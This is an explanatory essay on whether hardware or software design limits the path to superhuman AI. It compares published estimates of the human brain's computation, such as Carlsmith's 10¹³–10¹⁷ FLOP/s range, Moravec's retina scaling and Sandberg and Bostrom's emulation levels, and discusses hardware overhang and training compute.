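# Does computing power or system design limit the path to superhuman AI? Evidence from brain simulations and supercomputer comparisons

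## What does it mean for computing power or design to be the limit?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as understanding language, recognising objects or proving theorems. Since at least the 1970s, they have disagreed about what limits progress. Some think that machines fall short of people because computers are too slow and too small, and that machines will become more capable as computers grow. Others think that computers have been large enough for a long time, but that nobody yet knows what to make them compute. The same disagreement applies to superhuman AI, meaning systems that outdo the best people at most mental work.

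The human brain is relevant because it is the only thing known to have human-level ability. Researchers can compare computers with estimates of how much computation the brain performs, and simulating the brain on a supercomputer looks like a direct test. Judging either kind of evidence requires some facts about brains and computers and a clear definition of "limit."

### Brains and computers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons through branches called dendrites and sends its own signals along a long fibre called the axon. When the voltage across the cell's outer membrane reaches a threshold, a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the connections through which a spike from one neuron affects another. At a typical synapse, the spike releases chemicals that cross a narrow gap and shift the receiving neuron's voltage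 towards or away from its threshold. Modellers often represent the size of that shift as a single number, the synaptic weight. The weights change with experience and probably store much of what a brain has learned.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that the human brain has roughly 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Brains also contain slower chemical signals, direct electrical junctions between cells, and about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. Much of the dispute over the brain's computing power is about how much of this detail a model can leave out.

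Computer work is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. A graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Older works use millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a rougher measure of speed.

Besides arithmetic units, a computer needs enough memory, enough bandwidth to move data between memory and the processors in time, and, in a large machine, fast communication among thousands of processors. Traversed edges per second, which counts how fast a computer follows links in a large network, is one measure of this communication. If any of these runs short, the arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (2020), concentrates on FLOP/s but notes that they are often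 not the bottleneck in AI or in brain modelling. It cites a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Memory bandwidth can be just as limiting. A commenter on the online essay *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* considered a model with 10¹⁴ synapses running on a consumer graphics card, the Nvidia 4090. If each operation requires one byte from memory, the model needs 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and the card delivers about 10¹². Running the model would therefore take about a hundred cards, however fast each of them does arithmetic. "Computing power" covers several quantities, and a machine can have plenty of one but too little of another.

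### When is something the limit?

A factor is the binding constraint on progress if improving it alone would bring progress. Suppose a program's score on some task equals the smaller of two numbers, one for the available computing power and one for the quality of the known methods. At first computing power is 2 and methods are 5, so the score is 2. Doubling the computing power would raise the score to 4, but better methods would not change it. Ten years later, computing power has grown tenfold to 20 and methods are still at 5. The score is now 5, and faster computers would no longer raise it. Someone who had watched the score rise with computing power over that decade might well have forecast that it would keep doing so, even though methods had become the constraint. If somebody then finds a method worth 20, the score jumps to 20 at once, because enough computing power is already available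 (a situation known as hardware overhang).

In practice, more of one input can usually make up for having less of the other. The roboticist Hans Moravec's *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) gives an example from image processing. Programmers who wrote in interpreted Lisp, a convenient language, would need 10 to 100 times as many computers as those who wrote tight machine code. In exchange, they would finish a good program with less design work. In the toy example, this is closer to multiplying the two numbers to get the score. With 2 and 5, the score is 10, and doubling either number raises it to 20. Neither input is then the only limit, and the better one to increase is whichever costs less to double.

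Computer buyers regularly choose between spending on speed and spending on memory, as *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (Moravec, 1998) observes. In the Macintosh line, the main limit shifted from memory to speed within a few years. The first model, released in 1984, seemed very fast, but its eighth of a megabyte of memory confined it to small programs. An equally fast model with half a megabyte ran larger programs at a tolerable speed. With four megabytes and the same processor speed, the machine was intolerably slow, and models with processors ten times faster soon replaced it.

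"Design" also has two parts. Machine design is the arrangement of a computer's processors, memory and connections. Software design covers the algorithms, training methods and surrounding programs that turn computation into ability. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows how much machine design can matter. It had 256 chips wired specially for chess, and because of this wiring Moravec rated it at 3 million MIPS when it played chess but only a thousand MIPS for general purposes.

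Machine design of this sort acts much like extra computing power, since it gets more useful operations from the same amount of circuitry. It does not show which operations produce intelligence. Evidence that ordinary computers are badly arranged for simulating neurons reveals a fault in machine design, but does not establish whether people know how to write the software. Arguments that "design, not power, is the limit" often treat evidence of a fault in the machines as evidence that people do not know how to write the software.

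### Running a system and training it

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a system, and running compute is the number of operations per second needed to use it. Training can take far more operations than a single use. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, a network that sorts images into categories. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, while its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. A computer that sustains 10¹¹ FLOP/s could therefore classify ten images each second, but would have needed about three years to train the network.

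A computer that could run a system of human ability might be far too weak to create one. Comparisons with the brain mostly concern the computing power needed to run such a system, because they are based on what an adult brain does from second to second. They leave out the data and operations needed to produce the software. But once training is over, the result can be copied. Moravec expected in 1998 that big computers "at the factory" would do the learning and that robots with modest processors would carry the finished programs, which is roughly how AI companies now work.

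Training also makes computing power and design harder to separate, because it uses computation and data to produce software that no programmer would have known how to write. A developer who does not know how to program an ability by hand may still be able to produce it with computation, if a training method for it exists. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned the board game Go from about 5 million games against itself.

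### Three different goals

Writers on this subject often run together three projects that need different things.

The least demanding goal is to simulate the brain's parts. Researchers program simplified neurons and synapses in numbers similar to the brain's, connect them in some general pattern, and see whether the machine can keep up. Supercomputer runs with billions of neurons are evidence about this goal, as are neuromorphic chips, whose circuits are arranged like neurons, with memory beside the computing units. This work tests memory, communication and speed. The simulated network need not be able to do anything a brain can do, so a run at full human scale would not by itself show that a computer had matched human ability.

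Brain emulation requires much more, because the simulation must be accurate enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. The evidence comes from connectomes, which are maps of the connections in a nervous system, and from comparisons between a simulated animal's behaviour and a real one's. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had its connectome since 1986. Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had yet built a simulated worm that behaves like the living one across a wide range of situations. Since a network of 302 neurons is tiny by the standards of modern computing, the obstacle was more plausibly a lack of knowledge about how the individual cells and synapses work, which a connectome does not supply, than a lack of computing power.

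A third group of researchers wants to match the brain's abilities by any method. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence* (2007) that researchers are free to use methods that nobody has observed in people, including ones that take far more computing than people can do. The best evidence about this goal is how well AI systems perform tasks and how their performance changes when developers vary the computing power or the method.

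Estimates of the brain's computation also bear on how much computing power it would take to match the brain's abilities, though less directly than they seem to. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge when only one bridge is known. Counting the bricks in that bridge shows how many are enough, but a cleverer builder might need far fewer. Similarly, an estimate for the brain can suggest how much computing power would be enough to run a system with its abilities, given the right software. It doesn't establish the minimum or how hard that software is to find.

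### The two positions

Moravec's 1976 essay makes the classic case that computing power is the limit. He argued that because intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, it could not be that hard to construct. He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems. He thought researchers were spending their effort on efficient shortcuts that might not exist, when more powerful machines would let them test rival schemes and learn from the results. He compared them to people designing aircraft without a decent engine, writing that "[w]ith enough power anything will fly."

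McCarthy, who was Moravec's advisor at Stanford, doubted that computing power was the limit. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that even a billionfold increase might not be enough with the ideas of the time, and that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false". He granted that the shortest path to AI might well include a millionfold increase. In 2007 he still held that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs an enormous amount of calculation to equal a person at a task, its programmers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. He may be right, but computing power could still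 matter in practice, since it can be easier to obtain than that understanding.

Moravec's argument from history is better than his argument from aircraft. By his account in 1998, the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. After 1990, the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, objected in their exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998) that if knowledge limits a field, there is no particular reason to expect ability to track processor speed.

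The history fits Moravec's view without proving it, because methods changed as computers got faster. Early programs for reading print relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned letter shapes from examples replaced them as computers passed 100 MIPS, because faster machines had made such programs worth writing. Whether computing power or design is the limit may also depend on the task. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that a shortage of concepts was a plausible explanation for the failures of machine reasoning, but he found it "preposterous for sensing", where the raw data from eyes and ears alone could overwhelm a computer.

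Neither Moravec nor Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose hardware forecasts became the best known, believed that fast computers would be intelligent by themselves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and proposed getting the software by scanning the brain and copying its design. Moravec, looking back in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), described the growing computer as "a platform to evolve the algorithms". Both men expected the software to follow once the machines and instruments were good enough, and their critics reject this expectation. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review of his 2005 book, AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing fast but never compares its pace with that of hardware, so a reader cannot tell whether the software would be ready in time.

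A high estimate of the brain's computation supports Moravec's diagnosis that machines have been too weak. A low estimate implies that adequate machines already exist, so something else must explain any remaining shortfall. The online essay *Brain Efficiency* estimates that about a thousand graphics processors could run a thousand instances of a brain-sized network, and concludes that "we are limited by algorithmic knowledge". If that estimate is right, the computing power needed to run such a network is not the limit, but the computing power needed to train one still could be.

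## How much computation does the human brain perform?

Researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. The brain itself has no FLOP/s rating because neurons do not add or multiply pairs of numbers. Carlsmith considers a number of FLOP/s sufficient if a computer with that much processing power and the right software could perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. One of his examples is reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week, as well as an average reviewer would. He assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to make full use of its processing power.

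Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and relied mainly on three methods of estimating the brain's computation. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. The functional method starts with the computation a computer needs to approximate the work of one part of the brain, then scales that figure up to the whole brain. The limit method uses physics to calculate the most computation the brain's energy supply could support. He also briefly considered estimates based on how fast the brain moves information.

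### Counting spikes

The mechanistic method depends on the argument that a process inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The model still needs computation to pass spikes across synapses, determine when each neuron fires, and learn.

Carlsmith estimates how many spikes cross synapses each second by multiplying the number of synapses, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, by the average firing rate. This rate is uncertain. Recordings from living animals mostly give rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, while many older estimates used an average of about 100. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but even the recorded rates may be too high on average, because the usual recording methods tend to pick out active cells. One estimate is that over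 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that experimenters could overlook them.

Energy is a better guide, because every spike uses some. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the average neuron in the human cortex has enough energy for 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 if every assumption favours low energy use per spike. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith gives this evidence the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which means 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second.

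On the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP. Because a spike either arrives or does not, the computer doesn't need to multiply and only adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition also needs less precision than a standard FLOP, which works on 32-bit numbers. One study estimated that the strength of a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for the addition.

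A real synapse is more complicated, because its effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the timing may matter when several spikes arrive close together. In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for unidentified complications. Passing spikes across synapses then takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

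The neurons themselves can add substantially to the computation, even though each has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. A computer normally has to update a neuron's voltage at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, that means a thousand updates a second for a cell that fires once a second or less, which offsets most of the difference in number between neurons and synapses.

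The cost of an update depends on the neuron model:

- Artificial neural networks often use a function that passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, 10¹¹ neurons need 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- Izhikevich's spiking model needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. It can reproduce many known firing patterns, such as a neuron slowing down under steady stimulation.
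- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, needs 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond. That comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more than the task requires, partly because simpler models have had some success at predicting when real neurons fire. An integrate-and-fire model adds up a neuron's inputs and emits a spike when the sum passes a threshold. A version whose threshold changed over time predicted about 60% of the spikes from one common type of cortical cell and 82% from another. These results are limited evidence because such tests usually take a cell out of the brain and inject current directly into its body, bypassing any processing the dendrites would have done.

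Learning is the least understood of the three uses of computation, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Carlsmith considers how much computation known learning methods need. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, because each forward pass needs a similar backward pass.

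The brain's energy use also suggests a limit on how much computation learning adds. Lennie estimates that more than half of the energy in the neocortex goes to ordinary signalling. If energy use roughly tracks computation, learning would at most double the computation needed for signalling alone. That assumption is very uncertain, since a process that uses very little energy can still take enormous numbers of FLOP to simulate. Carlsmith estimates up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, about the same range as for transmission, and his overall estimate stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

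### How each input moves the result

If a brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, and its neurons fire once a second on average, 10¹⁴ spikes cross synapses each second. At 1 FLOP per spike, transmission takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If learning takes another 10 FLOP per spike, that adds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Izhikevich's neuron model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond simulated, so running it for every neuron adds 10¹¹ × 13 × 1,000, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The total is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than half of which is for simulating the neurons.

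With ten times as many synapses, transmission and learning take ten times as much computation, but updating the neurons takes no more, so the total rises only fivefold, to 1.2 × 10¹⁶. A tenfold higher firing rate has the same effect. A tenfold lower rate cuts the total by less than half, because the computer still has to update every neuron each millisecond. The total also rises to about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ if transmission takes 100 FLOP per spike instead of 1.

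Replacing Izhikevich's model with Hodgkin–Huxley raises the total to 1.2 × 10¹⁷, fifty times the original figure. The choice of neuron model, which is a judgement about how much detail matters, therefore changes the total in this example more than a tenfold error in either the synapse count or the firing rate would.

The budget counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Updating all 10¹⁴ synapses every millisecond would cause an even larger jump, because transmission would require 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁴. With 10¹⁵ synapses, it would require 10¹⁸. Some brain simulations do update every synapse at each time step. Carlsmith regards the extra computation as an engineering problem. Existing hardware for artificial networks often wastes time multiplying by zero, and some chip designers are already trying to avoid that.

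### What the budget may get wrong

Dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require. The simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body, but real dendrites can combine signals in more complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy on the project, argued that this might not add much computation, because a dendrite branches like a tree, so the number of places where signals can combine cannot exceed the number of inputs.

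Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and he allows another 10 for a nonlinear operation (one whose output is not simply proportional to its input) that decides the response, for a total of 1,010. If the dendrites instead form ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and performs its own nonlinear operation before passing the result to the cell body, the total is 1,120, about 11% more. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises only about elevenfold.

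The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that every input requires computation at every time step. In the main estimate, a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second needs only about 1 FLOP per millisecond for transmission. If the computer must also compute the activity of 100 branches every millisecond, the requirement could grow a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and cites one attempt to imitate a detailed model of a cortical neuron with a deep neural network, which would imply about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain.

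The estimate also leaves out several other kinds of signal. Neurons release neuropeptides, which are larger molecules that drift through the space between cells, but it may take about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Non-neuronal cells respond to nearby activity and probably influence synapses, but each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Both facts are fairly good reasons to expect that including these signals would add only a little computation.

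Carlsmith has a weaker case for leaving out electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one cell to the next. He omits them mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor, but one expert told him that a model would have to update them at every time step. With millisecond steps and one spike per second at ordinary synapses, electrical synapses would need to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones to avoid taking up most of the computation.

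The budget could also be far too high. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip without knowing how it works. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle would give an estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

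Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of several thousand neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. Many of these neurons may be repeating each other's signals, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable, and a computer would not need the repetition.

In his shorter account, Carlsmith is more persuaded by the arguments that less computation would be enough than by the arguments that more is necessary. But he adds that showing an amount is sufficient is generally easier than showing it is necessary.

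### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec avoided the question of cellular detail by starting with a task he knew how to program. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, processes images before sending them to the brain through about a million fibres in the optic nerve. He assumed its work was to detect edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. A person can distinguish about ten images a second. Multiplying a million fibres by 100 calculations and by ten images a second gives 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina.

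To get from the retina to the whole brain, Moravec scaled by size, using a factor of about 100,000, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second. He took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar later estimated 0.4 grams, which by itself lowers the factor to about 4,000. Carlsmith also considers scaling by neuron count, which gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and by synapse count, which gives 100,000 to a million. Across this whole range of factors, Moravec's estimate for the retina implies between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain.

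The retina does more than Moravec accounted for. It anticipates the position of moving objects, adapts to different levels of light, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that a retina sends down the optic nerve, and these networks require far more computation than Moravec estimated for the retina.

Carlsmith examines two of them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of over 0.7 with the real responses, while the retina's own trial-to-trial reliability was 0.8. A network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells captured about 80% of the explainable variation. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole human retina. With the same scaling factors as before, the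 brain would need between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

These higher numbers depend heavily on how many cells a network's computation is divided among. The salamander network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the output of a single cell, but most of that computation processes the image and can be reused for other cells. Carlsmith assumes that 2,500 cells share it, which gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. A typical experiment recorded only 5 to 15 cells, and dividing by that number would have made his figure for the retina about 200 times higher.

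The networks may also use more computation than they need. The salamander network handles a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier can process ten colour images a second at 224 by 224 pixels, and name the objects in them, with roughly half as much computation. Predicting every spike may be harder than doing the retina's job. Carlsmith treats these results as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than the mechanistic range.

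Scaling up from the retina also assumes that the rest of the brain resembles it. The retina probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, and its signals flow mostly in one direction, so it may do less computation than the same amount of cortex. Moravec argued that evolution may instead have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival.

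### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Researchers can make a similar calculation for the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes, by comparing it with neural networks that classify images. The comparison has some basis, because the early layers of these networks detect lines and edges, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do, and a model built on one such network explained about half of the explainable variation in the spikes of monkey neurons.

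Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image and comes close to human accuracy on a standard test with 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, and matching that rate would take the network about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then has to guess what share of the brain does the equivalent work, and how much more computation the network would need to match people fully, because networks like this fail on altered or unfamiliar images that people handle easily.

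For his middle case, he multiplies the required computation by 100, to 10¹² FLOP/s. He supposes that image classification uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity and that the visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task then uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by those shares gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Varying these guesses widens the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

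This agrees with the mechanistic estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence. For the high case, Carlsmith multiplies the compute by 1,000, a number he says he more or less "pulled … out of thin air". He also compares asking what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, which suggests that the question may not make sense.

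Nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler made a similar calculation for other skills in 2019. A speech recognition system with roughly human accuracy needed about 10⁹ FLOP/s. If the brain devotes at least 0.1% of its activity to the same task, the whole brain performs at most the equivalent of 10¹² FLOP/s. A translation system needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which gives an estimate of 10¹³ if translation takes 1% of the brain's activity. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports Drexler's conclusion that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the basic functional capacity of the brain. His estimates have the same weakness as those for the visual cortex, since the result would be a hundred times higher if translation took a hundredth of the share he assumed.

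### What the brain's energy could pay for

Under Landauer's principle, any physical system that erases information must release at least *k* × *T* × ln 2 of energy per bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The brain uses about 20 joules per second, or 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

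An ordinary FLOP erases information, because the inputs cannot be recovered from the answer. A result of 5 could have come from 2 + 3 or from 1 + 4. If a FLOP erased just one bit, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10²¹ FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the kind of multiplier circuits engineers build today. In 2016, Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, got a somewhat higher limit of 1.6 × 10²² operations per second because he used an energy figure of 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half what the formula gives at body temperature.

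A computer could need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to match a brain, because Landauer's principle limits only how many bits the brain can erase, and some computations need a great deal of work without erasing any. For example, only one pair of primes can produce a given product of two primes, so recovering the primes from the product loses no information. In principle this requires no erasure, although a computer may need an enormous number of FLOP to do it. In theory, a machine could carry out almost any computation with very few erasures if it kept enough information to run each step backwards.

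For the limit to hold, the brain would have to erase at least one bit for every FLOP that a computer would need to replace it. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought it erases many more. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, was less sure. He thought some processes in the brain might erase almost nothing, and that too little was known to rule this out. Carlsmith agreed with the majority, but he found that their best arguments concerned the brain's hardware and did not rely very directly on Landauer's principle.

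A biological measurement suggests that the brain computes at a rate far below the limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy to process information. If that held throughout the brain, its 20 watts would support roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bit operations per second, close to the mechanistic estimates. This is only a rough check, because a bit operation is not a FLOP.

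### Estimates by level of detail

Kurzweil's best-known estimates also count signals at synapses. In 1999, he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Most of the difference from the lower mechanistic figures comes from the rate he assumed for each connection. At one calculation per second, his estimate would be 10¹⁴.

In 2005, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the whole brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second, based on Lloyd Watts's sound localisation software, or 10¹⁵, based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum. For a simulation good enough to reproduce a particular person's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations for each of 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second, to cover complicated interactions in the dendrites. This gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

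In their 2008 study of whole brain emulation, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at successive levels of biological detail. AI Impacts reproduces the estimates for the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A simulation of electrophysiology, which follows the electrical state of each part of every neuron, would need 10²² FLOP/s. Tracking the metabolome, the chemicals involved in cell metabolism, would need 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

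Their lowest level uses much the same inputs as the mechanistic method but counts computation at every time step. Carlsmith points out that these inputs do not seem to produce their estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, since 10¹⁵ synapses, at 10 FLOP per time step and 1,000 steps per second, would require 10¹⁹. If computation were counted only when spikes arrived, at one per second per synapse, the same inputs would give 10¹⁶.

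More detailed simulations must track more quantities, and there is no obvious place to stop adding detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's most detailed case, which simulates the random behaviour of single molecules, would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation in 2012 and about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for a molecular one in 2018. Nobody has shown that the brain's abilities depend on molecular detail, so an emulation that includes it could use nearly all of its computation on processes that don't affect thought.

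The table sets the main estimates side by side. Some of the authors counted "calculations", which need not equal FLOP.

| Estimate | Method | Main assumptions | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, cells and synapses | Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second at 1 to 100 FLOP each, plus neuron models and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Mechanistic | 10¹⁴ connections at 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
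| Kurzweil, 2005, upper bound | Mechanistic | 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second at 1,000 calculations each | 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | Mechanistic | Simulated neurons and synapses, updated at every time step | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | Mechanistic | Electrical state of each part of every neuron | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | Mechanistic | Chemicals of the cells' metabolism as well | 10²⁵ |
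| Moravec's retina | Functional | 10⁹ calculations per second, scaled up by 10³ to 10⁶ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural-network models of the retina | Functional | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, scaled up by 10³ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex | Functional | Image classifier at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, adjusted for accuracy and share of the brain | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Drexler | Functional | Speech, translation and other AI systems, each matched to a share of the brain | Under 10¹⁵ |
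| Landauer's principle | Limit | 20 watts, body temperature, one bit erased per FLOP | About 7 × 10²¹ |

### How much is probably enough?

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. He thinks it unlikely (under 10% probability) that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and he says neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the matter.

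"More likely than not" still allows a 40% or greater chance that 10¹⁵ is too little. He acknowledges that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. Several published estimates also agree mainly because they use the same method, multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate, so a flaw in that method would affect all of them.

Even so, the two figures have very different implications for whether computing power is the limit. In 2020, ten graphics chips costing $10,000 each could together reach a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Reaching 10²¹ FLOP/s would take ten million of them.

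## Why can the brain's computing power not be measured directly?

Engineers can check a computer chip's FLOP/s rating by running a test program. The brain does not compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), so every estimate in the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s depends on a judgment about what a computer would have to reproduce. Brain measurements can inform that judgment but not settle it, and many of the most useful measurements do not exist.

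### What "equivalent" could mean

Carlsmith extends his bridge comparison to show why the decision is needed. Suppose the only known bridge is made of steel. A builder could work out how many bricks would make a bridge that carries the same traffic. But the number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge is undefined until someone says what the two bridges must have in common. Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" into four groups and finds a problem with each.

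The simplest meaning of the brain's computing power is the number of FLOP/s required to do everything a brain can do, by any method. This number is the most relevant to AI, but studying the brain does not reveal it, because the brain's methods may be wasteful. Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, expected the brain to do at least some tasks with methods that are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, estimates based on the brain would be close to the true minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

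A stricter definition requires the computer to do the tasks in the way the brain does, so it must specify how similar the two have to be. One model might have a single simple unit per neuron, while another tracks every dendrite or every ion channel (a pore that lets charged particles through a cell's membrane). These models all resemble the brain to some degree, but they need very different amounts of computation. Keeping only the details that affect what the brain can do leads back towards the looser definition, which lets the computer perform the tasks by any method.

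A third group counts only systems that people could create with a realistic amount of training and engineering. This suits AI developers, but the answer then depends on training methods as well as on the brain, and could change whenever someone invents a better training method.

Finally, a researcher can rate the brain as if it were a manufactured computer, for example by counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one operation. Counting spikes this way needs a justification. If the justification is that one FLOP can replace the spike without harming performance, or that the two processes are alike, the researcher is then using one of the other definitions.

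Carlsmith avoids these problems by asking only for an amount of computing power that is enough to match the brain. This question has more than one correct answer, since if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, so is 10¹⁸. Two researchers can therefore publish very different figures without disagreeing about any fact.

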